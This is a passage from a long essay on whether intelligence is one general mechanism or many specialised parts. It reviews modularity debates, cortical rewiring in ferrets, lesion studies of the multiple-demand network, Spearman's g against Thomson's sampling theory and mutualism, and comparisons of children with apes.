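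Fodor's other objection, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), is that something has to route inputs to the right modules. A module for detecting cheats is useful only if it receives situations that involve social exchange. Some mechanism has to pick these out from everything else a person sees and hears. Because that mechanism must be able to examine situations of every kind, it is more general than the module. A modularist could add another module to do the sorting, but then something would have to decide what that module receives.

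The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered the routing objection in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. Thousands of kinds of molecule drift in the same fluid inside a cell, and each enzyme acts only on those that fit it, so the cell needs no dispatcher to send molecules to the right enzyme. In the same way, every module could have access to the same pool of information and react only to items that match its template, so nothing would need to understand a situation before a module took it up. Other defenders of modules, such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers, drop the requirement of strict encapsulation. They define a module by its function and suggest that people find relevant facts by quick, fallible searches.

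Barrett's reply counters the claim that routing requires a clever general mechanism. It is less effective on the puddle example, because several modules might react at once, and the person still has to decide which explanation is best overall. People often do this badly and overlook facts they know, as we would expect if they rely on rough searches. But they do it well enough that some process must combine information from different domains. The common pool is also a general component, even if it isn't an intelligent one. Defining modules more loosely makes massive modularity easier to defend, but it also weakens the thesis and so gives critics less to dispute.

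### The same circuit everywhere?

The case for a general learner starts from how similar the cortex looks throughout. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that almost all of it has six layers, similar types of cell, and narrow columns of neurons that run from top to bottom. He proposed that every region performs the same basic operation, and that visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly in what it is connected to. If he was right, evolution could have enlarged the human cortex by adding more of the same circuit, rather than a new part for each ability.

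Cannell builds on this idea. On his account, what is innate is the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and people learn all their important mental procedures. He cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and who process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. (He gives the success of artificial neural networks as further support.)

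Neuroscientists have long found the same areas in the same places in brain after brain, and Cannell concedes that this favours his opponents. But a general learner could produce the same pattern, because nerves from the eyes and ears also arrive at the same places in everyone, and areas that receive similar inputs could learn similar things. The larger difficulty is that the cortex isn't uniform in detail. Primary visual cortex is unusually dense with neurons, and the layer that receives most sensory input is thick there and barely visible in motor cortex. Cannell's own plan of the brain also includes parts that are built differently from the cortex, among them the cerebellum, the hippocampus (for memory) and the basal ganglia (for control), so even on his view the general learner is made of several different parts working together.

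### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A better test of Mountcastle's idea is to give a region input it doesn't normally receive. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature at birth. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains, surgeons damage a midbrain structure that normally receives fibres from the eye, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station below the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

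By the time the animals grew up, their auditory cortex had taken on several features of visual cortex. Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, but according to *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, the rewired cortex contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found groups of neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, a typical feature of primary visual cortex. Individual neurons were about as selective as normal visual ones, but their arrangement was less orderly. The experimenters had not altered the connections within the cortex, so the new input must have caused these changes.

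*Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) tested whether ferrets could use rewired auditory cortex to see. The researchers rewired only one side of each brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test clearly. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, and the ferrets went left. They still did so after losing the usual visual relay on that side, but mostly stopped responding to the light after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

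The ferrets' choices show that they classed the light with other lights, which is impressive for a region that normally processes sound. Mind Hacks concludes that they also experienced the light as something seen, but their choices don't show this. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the ferrets detected lights and told them apart from sounds, but nobody showed that they used the new line-detecting neurons to recognise the angle of a line, let alone an object. Makin and Krakauer think the region applied a basic operation, detecting signals, to an unusual input, and they deny that cortex can ever take on a wholly new function.

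They also describe an experiment on mice in which researchers destroyed the patch of cortex that responds to one whisker. No neighbouring neurons switched to that whisker, as they might have if cortex were a flexible learner. Neurons that already responded weakly to it became more responsive, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on this one. This is good evidence that neurons in an adult brain can't freely take on new roles, though it can't show what a newborn brain could do.

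Makin and Krakauer's interpretation of the ferret results is easier to reconcile with a general learner than they suggest. They quote the original researchers' conclusion that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the sense, which is a modest version of Mountcastle's proposal. Sight and hearing are different enough for this to count as one mechanism with more than one use. But both involve finding patterns in a stream of sensory signals, so we can't tell from this result whether the same mechanism could learn grammar or plan a journey.

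### A network for difficult tasks

Some regions are active in a much wider range of tasks. Those in the multiple-demand (MD) network become more active when almost any mental task gets harder. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, describe nine patches in the frontal and parietal lobes (the front and upper back of the brain), the insula and part of the temporal lobe. These patches respond when people take memory tests, mentally rotate shapes or solve a maze with eye movements. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) adds that MD activity rises with task difficulty for both sentences and strings of made-up words, while a separate network processes the language itself.

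Mione and colleagues propose that the network builds a model of the current task by combining the goal, the rules and whatever the person sees or hears. If this is right, the network could be part of the answer to Fodor, because it would be a place where information from many specialised regions comes together. Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it, so researchers also study people with brain damage.

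Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients whose brain injuries were at least two years old. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems where prior knowledge is little help. They estimated how much of it each patient had lost by comparing puzzle scores with the scores expected from the patient's age and vocabulary. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand (MD) network had lost more, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was 0.04. Damage to the language network did predict lower scores on a test of listing words by their first letter, while damage to the MD network didn't.

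With a correlation of −0.30, MD damage accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in patients' losses. Some of the rest is measurement error, but 9 percent is small for a system thought to be the basis of intelligence. The study also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, a loss of language, which limits what it can show about severe language damage. Woolgar and colleagues note that other research has found complex thinking in people with severe aphasia.

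*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger correlation of −0.53 between MD damage and IQ in a smaller group of 32 patients. The correlation was −0.39 without nine patients who had taken part in earlier research. The researchers also gave the patients tasks closer to everyday life. In one, people pretended to try out for a hotel job and had nine minutes to divide equally among three sorting tasks. The patients were off by a total of 335 seconds on average, and healthy people by 158. Patients still did worse after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence, and MD damage did not reliably predict who would struggle. Most of the lifelike tasks did not correlate with one another.

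Smith and colleagues conclude that everyday tasks draw on many processes, so damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. The study had only 32 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of MD damage. Even so, it is some of the best evidence for the claim that the brain is a set of specialised parts, because everyday problems are more like running a hotel desk than completing a pattern of shapes.

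A London group doubts that the whole MD network matters even for puzzles. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with right frontal damage solved 6.5, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with damage elsewhere 8.1, which was not reliably worse than the healthy group. Neither the presence of MD damage nor its extent predicted performance.

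This seems to contradict Woolgar and colleagues, but the two groups measured damage differently. Woolgar's group measured how much of the MD network a patient had lost, while Cipolotti's group measured what share of the injury lay inside the network. By Cipolotti's measure, a tiny injury entirely inside the network scores 100 percent, and a huge one that destroys half the network and much else may score 30. Only 23 of the patients with brain scans had no MD damage, too few for a good comparison group. Cipolotti's result is therefore weak evidence against the MD network as a whole but fairly good evidence that its right frontal part matters most.

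*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 247 patients. In one new test, people chose which set of coloured numbers followed the same abstract rule as another set. Healthy people got 79 percent right, patients with damage towards the back of the brain 77 percent, and those with right frontal damage 63 percent. A second test asked whether a conclusion followed from two statements, such as who is braver than whom. Both tests, and Raven's matrices, depended on similar right frontal regions. But listing words, and naming the colour of ink while ignoring the printed word, depended mainly on the left frontal lobe. So several kinds of reasoning seem to share a part of the brain that other kinds of mental control don't need in the same way.

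Other lesion studies suggest that connections matter as much as regions. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a study of 241 patients, links the g factor (the next section discusses what it means) to damage in frontal and parietal cortex and in the fibres between them. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) studied patients with slow-growing brain tumours and concluded that deficits usually reflect a combination of damage to regions and connections.

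Recent scanning work also makes the network look less like a single mechanism. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025) indicates that the shared regions represent a rule differently depending on whether it is seen or heard. In *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026) scanned people as they began blocks of easy or hard trials. MD regions became less active at the start of the harder blocks, although they become more active while people carry out hard tasks. In a further experiment, people's pupils shrank at the start of harder tasks, whereas mental effort normally widens them. Gezici and colleagues think that setting up a plan and carrying it out make different demands. Both demands are general, since they arise in memory tasks and in judging shapes by touch.

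### Hanson's large toolbox

Robin Hanson accepts that human thinking is unusually general, but he attributes this to the brain having many parts rather than one powerful part. In *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts from the metabolism of single-celled organisms. A cell has to make everything it needs from what is around it. Cells that can live in many environments have a large library of enzymes, many of which they don't need at any given time. Making the extra enzymes takes a lot of resources, but it gives the cell many ways to turn the same ingredients into the same product. Evolution can then change one pathway without ruining the cell, and the change is sometimes an improvement.

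Hanson illustrates this with a simple circuit that has four inputs, four outputs and sixteen logic gates between them. Many different wirings produce the same behaviour, so a random search can keep rewiring the circuit without breaking it until it finds a new behaviour. He writes that with only four gates every behaviour is still possible, but the search gets stuck. Four can't be right, because there are about 18 billion billion possible behaviours and far fewer ways to wire four gates. But his argument depends only on the spare capacity, and that part holds. He contrasts the circuit with the skeleton, which has no spare bones available for new uses and which evolution changes slowly.

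He suggests that the brain is more like metabolism than a skeleton. It would have an extra-large set of modules that can connect in many ways, "plus some simple general ways to search in the space of tool combinations". Evolution does some of this searching over generations, each person does some while learning, and culture does some as people copy each other's methods. On this view, a person learns chess by finding a combination of existing tools for recognising patterns, remembering sequences and imagining movements. She doesn't need a chess module, or a general learner that builds one from scratch.

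Hanson says this explains why people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and why they can often recover from brain damage by using other parts. A flexible general learner would also explain both facts, so they aren't evidence for his view over that one. Some lesion results are harder for Hanson's view to explain. Woolgar's patients still had problems at least two years after their injuries, which suggests the brain doesn't have good substitutes for every part. Hanson allows for this by saying a few tools may be much more important than the rest.

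The "simple general ways to search" are the part of Hanson's view that most resembles a general learner. If the search is crude and nearly all the power comes from the tools, he is close to Vinding. But if a good search can turn modest tools into almost any skill, it matters more than the tools and starts to look like the thing Vinding denies. Hanson doesn't say in his post how powerful the search is. He wrote the post to explain why brains might be general, and he presents the design as plausible rather than confirmed by neuroscientists.

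### What would count as a special thing?

The parts claim allows a tool to have many uses. A kitchen knife cuts many kinds of food, but cooking a meal takes other tools too. The claim is therefore compatible with sensory areas that share a basic operation, and with an MD network that contributes to most hard tasks, provided that people also need many other parts and that these vary independently. An extreme version, in which every task has its own machinery, is false, but neither Minsky nor Hanson held it, and Vinding's argument doesn't depend on it.

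A brain region could be active in every hard task and still contribute little, so finding such a region would not be enough to refute the claim that intelligence is only a collection of tools. Injury and training are better tests. The injuries studied so far are evidence against a single mechanism, because damage to the multiple-demand (MD) network spares much of language, and damage in scattered parts of the brain disrupts everyday tasks.

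Training studies also provide some evidence against a general mechanism. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind. People improved at the tasks they practised and at similar ones, but the better-controlled studies showed no convincing improvement in reasoning or school subjects. A general mechanism might still exist but be difficult to strengthen.

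A general learner would be a more serious problem for the parts claim than the MD network is. If all of the cortex learned by the same rule, and regions differed only because of their inputs, then one mechanism would have produced the adult brain's many specialised parts and could make new ones as needed. The reading area shows that learning can produce a specialised part, and the ferrets show that input can reshape a sensory region in early life. To make a convincing case for a general learner, researchers would have to show that a region can take over an unrelated job, such as language or planning, and do it about as well as the usual region. They would also have to show that it succeeded by the same learning rule, and not because it already had suitable circuits. The ferret experiments did not go that far, and the differences between regions, along with the separate roles of structures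 such as the hippocampus, make it unlikely that one rule accounts for all of the brain's learning. The evidence fits a brain with some widely shared machinery for learning and control, and many specialised parts that this machinery can't replace.

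## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

Test scores are the strongest psychological evidence against the parts claim. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, at remembering strings of digits and at arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern. If each task needed its own tools, we would expect vocabulary to be a poor predictor of performance with the blocks.

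### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, using schoolchildren's marks. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. French had a correlation of 0.67 with both English and maths, and English had a correlation of 0.64 with maths. Even the ability to tell musical pitches apart had a correlation of 0.66 with marks in classics. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in almost every varied set of mental tests.

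Spearman thought that each mark depended on a general ability, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to the subject. If so, two subjects correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their "loadings" (each subject's correlation with *g*). Nobody can observe *g* directly, but the correlations between three subjects are enough to calculate their loadings. For French, we multiply its correlations with English and maths (0.67 × 0.67) and divide by the correlation between English and maths (0.64). The English and maths loadings cancel out, leaving the square of the French loading, 0.70. French therefore has a loading of about 0.84, and the same method gives 0.80 for both English and maths.

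A fourth subject, classics, can be used to test the theory. It correlated 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.70 with maths. Dividing each correlation by the other subject's loading gives three estimates of the loading of classics: 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88. If there is a single general factor, the estimates should be equal apart from chance, and they are fairly close. Larger sets of tests fitted a single factor less well, because similar tests correlated more strongly than *g* could explain. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy, with tests grouped under broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability, and *g* at the top because the broad abilities also correlate. In practice, a computer finds the factors that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

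According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence test scores. In one Scottish sample, for example, scores on the 11 parts of a standard adult IQ test had correlations with one another between 0.14 and 0.72, and *g* accounted for about 48 percent of the variance. The share depends on which tests researchers include and who takes them.

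The factor also predicts school grades, job performance and how long people live. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples that covered too narrow a range of ability. For job performance, psychologists long quoted a correlation of 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that this figure relied on excessive corrections and lowered it to 0.31, and their later review of studies from this century found 0.22. In 2011, Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies of more than a million people and found that scoring 15 IQ points higher in youth was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of dying during the decades that followed.

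### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. For *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), he and his students used dice to imitate ten tests. The score on each test was the sum of certain dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. The group threw 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's own check for a general factor, which should give a value near 1 if such a factor exists. The dice gave an average of 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version of the check. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability "is a fiction". He argued that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish it from many overlapping abilities.

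Thomson developed this idea into the sampling theory, which he set out in full in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951). Suppose a mind has N small elements, all equally important, and that people differ in how good each element is. The elements are independent, so how good one is doesn't predict how good the others are. One test uses a random share p₁ of the elements, another uses a random share p₂, and the score on each test is the sum of the elements it uses.

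The first test uses p₁N elements and the second uses p₂N. The chance that both use a given element is p₁ × p₂, so on average they share p₁p₂N elements. Only the shared elements make the scores rise and fall together. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If the mind has 100 elements and two tests each use a random 60 of them, the tests share 36 elements on average. The expected correlation is 36/60, or 0.6, which is high for two mental tests.

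This reproduces Spearman's pattern as well as the size of the correlations. The square root of p₁p₂ is √p₁ multiplied by √p₂, so each correlation is again the product of two numbers, one for each test. Spearman would call each number the test's loading on *g*, but in Thomson's theory it is the square root of the share of the mind that the test uses. The formula gives an average, and particular draws vary around it less as the number of elements grows. Thomson checked this for a mind with only 12 elements, which meant working through 1,078,110 cases by hand.

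The statistician Cosma Shalizi ran a modern version on a computer for *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests, each of which used several hundred abilities. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, the same share as in the Scottish sample. That share was unusually high, and the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29 percent. Shalizi also points out that whenever all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, there must be a factor on which every test has a positive loading, so finding one adds no further information. Showing that *g* is partly inherited doesn't establish that it is a single ability either, because if genes influence each of the independent abilities, they also influence any sum of them.

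Hanson remarked in a post on Overcoming Bias that independent modules could still produce a common factor, which relies on the same kind of overlap. Someone with a poor module for holding a sequence in mind will be worse at mental arithmetic, following directions and understanding long sentences. Because this overlap between tasks is enough to produce a common factor, the modules themselves don't have to correlate. This answers a question Baumann left open when he wrote that human modules "happen to correlate" for a reason he didn't yet understand.

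### What the sampling theory costs the parts claim

Two IQ tests of Thomson's time had a correlation of about 0.75, so by his formula each would have to use about three-quarters of the mind. He acknowledged that this was awkward, but suggested that similar tests might draw on one region of the mind and use most of the elements there. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a suitable choice of regions could explain almost any set of correlations.

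Shalizi notes that his simulated scores pass a statistical test for having just one factor, but scores on real intelligence tests fail it. Real minds therefore have more structure than a random draw from one pool. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, report this objection but doubt that the evidence for it is robust.

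*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman with a more basic criticism. Each of Thomson's elements can contribute to any test, so Tredoux considers it a small piece of general ability and concludes that Thomson only divided *g* into parts. Tredoux also objects that hard problems require steps in the right order, and that Thomson's theory doesn't explain what would organise the elements.

I think this criticism is half right, and the same point is a difficulty for Vinding.

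The elements vary independently, so strengthening any one of them would not raise every score, as strengthening Spearman's *g* would. But they are reusable, and any two tests in the worked example share 36 of their 60 elements. Thomson himself concluded that the mind has "hardly any structure" and, unlike the body, no organs, so it would not be a collection of specialised tools. Hanson's version, in which each module has its own job and most tasks combine many modules, suits the parts claim better and also fits the evidence that brain injuries can impair some abilities and spare others.

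Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. *Measuring mental capacity* describes a modern version of Thomson's model as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply very different brains. Researchers therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as how abilities change over time.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a theory called mutualism, in which abilities, unlike Thomson's elements, affect one another. They start out independent and come to correlate because each helps the others grow. For example, knowing more words helps a child follow explanations, and reasoning well helps the child work out what new words mean. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that help each other thrive.

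In the model, each ability has a ceiling, K, which depends on genes and environment. On its own, the ability would grow along an S-shaped curve until it reached K. Other abilities add to its growth, in proportion to their own level and to the strength of the link, M. With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the equation for the first is:

growth of x₁ = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁M x₁x₂/K₁

Here a₁ sets the speed of growth. When growth stops, the equation reduces to x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂, so the ability ends up above its own ceiling, K₁, by an amount that depends on the other ability. If M is 0.2 and both of a person's ceilings are 10, both abilities settle at 12.5. If another person has a ceiling of 12 for the first ability and 10 for the second, her abilities settle at about 14.6 and 12.9. Her second ability is higher than the first person's only because her first ability is higher and raises it more.

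If the two ceilings vary independently and by the same amount across people, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38 in this example. A fairly weak link can therefore produce a substantial correlation without a common cause.

Mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will later improve faster in another, which a single fixed cause does not imply. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 785 people aged 14 to 25, who took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The team found the same pattern in 227 younger children in 2019. These results favour mutualism, but the researchers only observed people's development, so good schools or ambitious parents could also have produced the pattern.

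Training experiments could rule out such explanations, and their results have been less encouraging. As the working-memory studies showed, practice rarely produces convincing gains on unrelated tests. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the model needs only weak links, some of which can be negative. The final levels in the model also depend only on the ceilings and the links, so a few weeks of practice that lifts an ability without raising its ceiling should have no lasting effect, even on that ability. This reconciles the theory with most of the failed experiments, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

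Schooling is a much longer form of training. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year raises IQ by about one to five points. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had earlier examined which abilities account for such gains, using data from 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a varied set of tests at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*. This suggests that IQ can rise without any change in a general ability. It is also a problem for mutualism, since years of improvement in some skills should have spread to others.

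### Bottlenecks shared by many tasks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, adds structure to Thomson's theory. A verbal test uses verbal processes and a spatial test uses spatial ones, but both also use executive processes, which keep the goal in mind and suppress distractions. Different tests can use different executive processes. As long as the processes used by the tests overlap enough, a general factor will appear even if no process contributes to every test.

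The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a strong verbal process can make up for a weak one, but no executive process can make up for another. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to remember a rule and ignore a misleading pattern. If she has a 90 percent chance of doing each, and the two are independent, her chance of doing both is 81 percent. If she remembers the rule only half the time, her chance of doing both falls to 45 percent, however good her spatial skills are.

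Tests that rely heavily on executive processes should therefore have higher loadings on *g*. Repeating a list of digits backwards does have a higher loading than repeating it forwards. The theory also predicts stronger correlations among people of low ability, because a weak executive process limits their scores on many different tests. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling supported this prediction. A single cause doesn't imply this pattern, but mutualism can also explain it.

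A more direct test went against the theory. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg et al., 2021) reanalysed data from 228 adults who had taken 18 short tests of reasoning, speed and memory, as well as three reaction-time tasks. In one task, they responded to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In another, they watched a stream of letters for an italic X. The third measured how quickly they could choose between up to four positions. The analysis used how much people slowed down as each task became harder.

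According to process overlap theory, several separate executive processes produce the correlations between tests, so selective attention and sustained attention should each explain a different part of them. Troche and colleagues found instead that both kinds of attention and decision speed all explained the same part, as they might if a single cause affected all of these measures. They note that other executive processes could still behave as the theory predicts. The study also covered only two kinds of attention and three broad intelligence scores, so it counts against the theory without refuting it.

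### General factors in other animals

Researchers can test whether *g* is a product of schooling or of the way people design IQ tests by studying other animals. They have given mice, birds, dogs and primates sets of tasks such as learning a maze, reaching food behind a barrier or remembering where food is. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between such tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.29. The average in the Scottish sample of people was about 0.42.

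Animals that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others, but the evidence for a general factor is weak. In Thomson's model, a correlation of 0.185 would mean that a typical task uses less than a fifth of the available elements. But there are simpler explanations. Animal tests are often short and unreliable, which lowers correlations, while differences in hunger or boldness can raise them by affecting every task.

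Comparisons between species give a stronger factor. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and one factor accounted for about 65 percent of the variance. But differences in brain size, diet and social life can make one species better than another at many things, so this result doesn't show that one mechanism makes some individuals cleverer than others of their own species.

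### Is IQ like GDP?

Vinding compared IQ with a country's GDP in response to Baumann's remark about modules. Van der Maas and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting thermometers with economic indexes. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. If *g* is like an index, it summarises how well people do on mental tests but doesn't cause their performance, so we shouldn't expect to find it somewhere in the brain.

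The comparison shows that a number can be informative without measuring one underlying thing, but it doesn't show that *g* is such a number. Economies also have common causes, since a power cut or a banking crisis can damage nearly every industry at once. Industries also help one another grow by trading, much as abilities help one another develop in mutualism. Kaufman's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* describes a possible common cause of differences in test scores, which is harmful mutations or problems in development that affect many mental mechanisms. Nobody would call this a faculty of intelligence.

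At the end of his conversation with Baumann, Gloor replies that general intelligence must still be crucial because "something has to explain" why some people can achieve so much more than others. But the explanation could be a long list of things. In Thomson's experiment, some imaginary boys did well on most of the ten tests only because many of their dice had landed well. Gloor could accept this and still keep his practical point. If people with high scores achieve much more in a world full of useful tools, that matters whether their advantage comes from one mechanism or many.

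Changes in scores between generations are harder to explain with a single underlying quantity. James Flynn found that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 IQ points on a test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points in arithmetic, even though the two abilities correlate among children of the same generation. Whatever raised scores therefore didn't affect all abilities equally. A common cause could still explain the correlation within a generation, because differences between children of the same generation may have different causes from changes over time.

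The existence of *g* rules out one version of the parts claim, in which every task uses its own independent tools and no tool affects another, because correlations between test scores would then be near zero. But *g* describes differences between people, so it can't show how any one person's mind works. If everyone in a town had exactly the same powerful general learner, they would all rely mainly on it for every test, but it wouldn't produce a *g* factor, because it would give nobody an advantage. Any *g* factor in the town's scores would have to come from something else, such as differences in how well people had slept.

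## Do humans owe their power to their brains or to their culture?

Comparing people's test scores can't show how much the human brain contributes to human power, because everyone who takes the tests has a human brain. Comparing people with other animals is more informative, and it is the main test of the boundary claim, that the ability to achieve goals depends largely on things other than cognitive ability.

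### The lion and the tribe of thirty

Baumann argued that a person without technology and a lion "rule the Earth equally little". In his view, billions of people have made each of us more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge, and the lion was unlucky that nobody did the same for it. Vinding added that a clever brain would be powerless in a body without arms or legs. He credited human success to upright walking, hands with fine control, vocal cords, and a brain that can acquire culture.

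Vinding extends the comparison to chimpanzees in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, in a passage Sotala quotes in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. He writes that thirty humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Humans are much better at accumulating information, especially through language, but he calls this ability "humble and almost useless" in itself and says it becomes powerful when millions of people cooperate.

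In his 2020 essay on chimpanzees, Vinding calls the gap between them and humans in language and accumulated technology a zero-to-one difference, since chimpanzees have neither. He argues that nobody can repeat this step. For example, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer successor to humans could only make the predictions slightly better. He also thinks the step came late, since early humans probably had the potential to learn mathematics but no culture that could teach it.

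The timing supports Vinding's view. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has had brains roughly as large as today's from the start, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. Humans with similar brains have therefore had very different amounts of power.

His claim that the step can't be repeated is less convincing, because any new ability goes from zero to one when it first appears, as writing and spaceflight did. Improvements in degree can also matter more than the first step. The earliest steam engines only pumped water out of mines, and better versions later drove factories and railways.

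Chimpanzees may have a slight capacity for cumulative culture too. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees in Zambia had a puzzle box for three months and none solved it. After the researchers trained a few of them to open it, 14 others learned how. This shows that chimpanzees can learn from one another what they failed to work out alone, though it is far from a technology that keeps improving.

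### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

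| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what later sets them apart. They also mention the possibility that humans may be distinguished by a grasp of causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts, since children did better on several tasks that involved hidden causes.

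Other primatologists objected that the test was unfair. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, pointed out that members of another species tested the apes, while the children had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks too, and that the children were shyer than the apes. The team also clarified that apes do learn by watching, but often prefer their own way of solving a problem, while children follow the demonstrated method.

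A more serious problem is that the children had spent their lives with people who point at things, while most apes in such studies had not, as *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) notes. In an earlier experiment, children and apes had to follow a pointing finger to find hidden objects, and the two apes who had grown up among people did about as well as the children. Two apes are too few to settle the matter, but upbringing could explain part of the gap.

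The tie on physical tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). If the tests can't separate baboons from chimpanzees, they could miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children. The children's brains also had years of growth ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

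Vinding says that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. The claim became famous through Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who could remember the positions of numerals flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and people later matched him after practising the task.

Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right, their result does not establish the boundary claim, because learning from others is itself a cognitive ability. The result does suggest that human cognition is specialised, which supports the parts claim. Brain size may matter as well. *Reading wild minds* compared seven primate species in competitive games and found that species with larger brains were better at anticipating an opponent, while the size of their social groups made no difference.

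### Explorers who starved where others lived well

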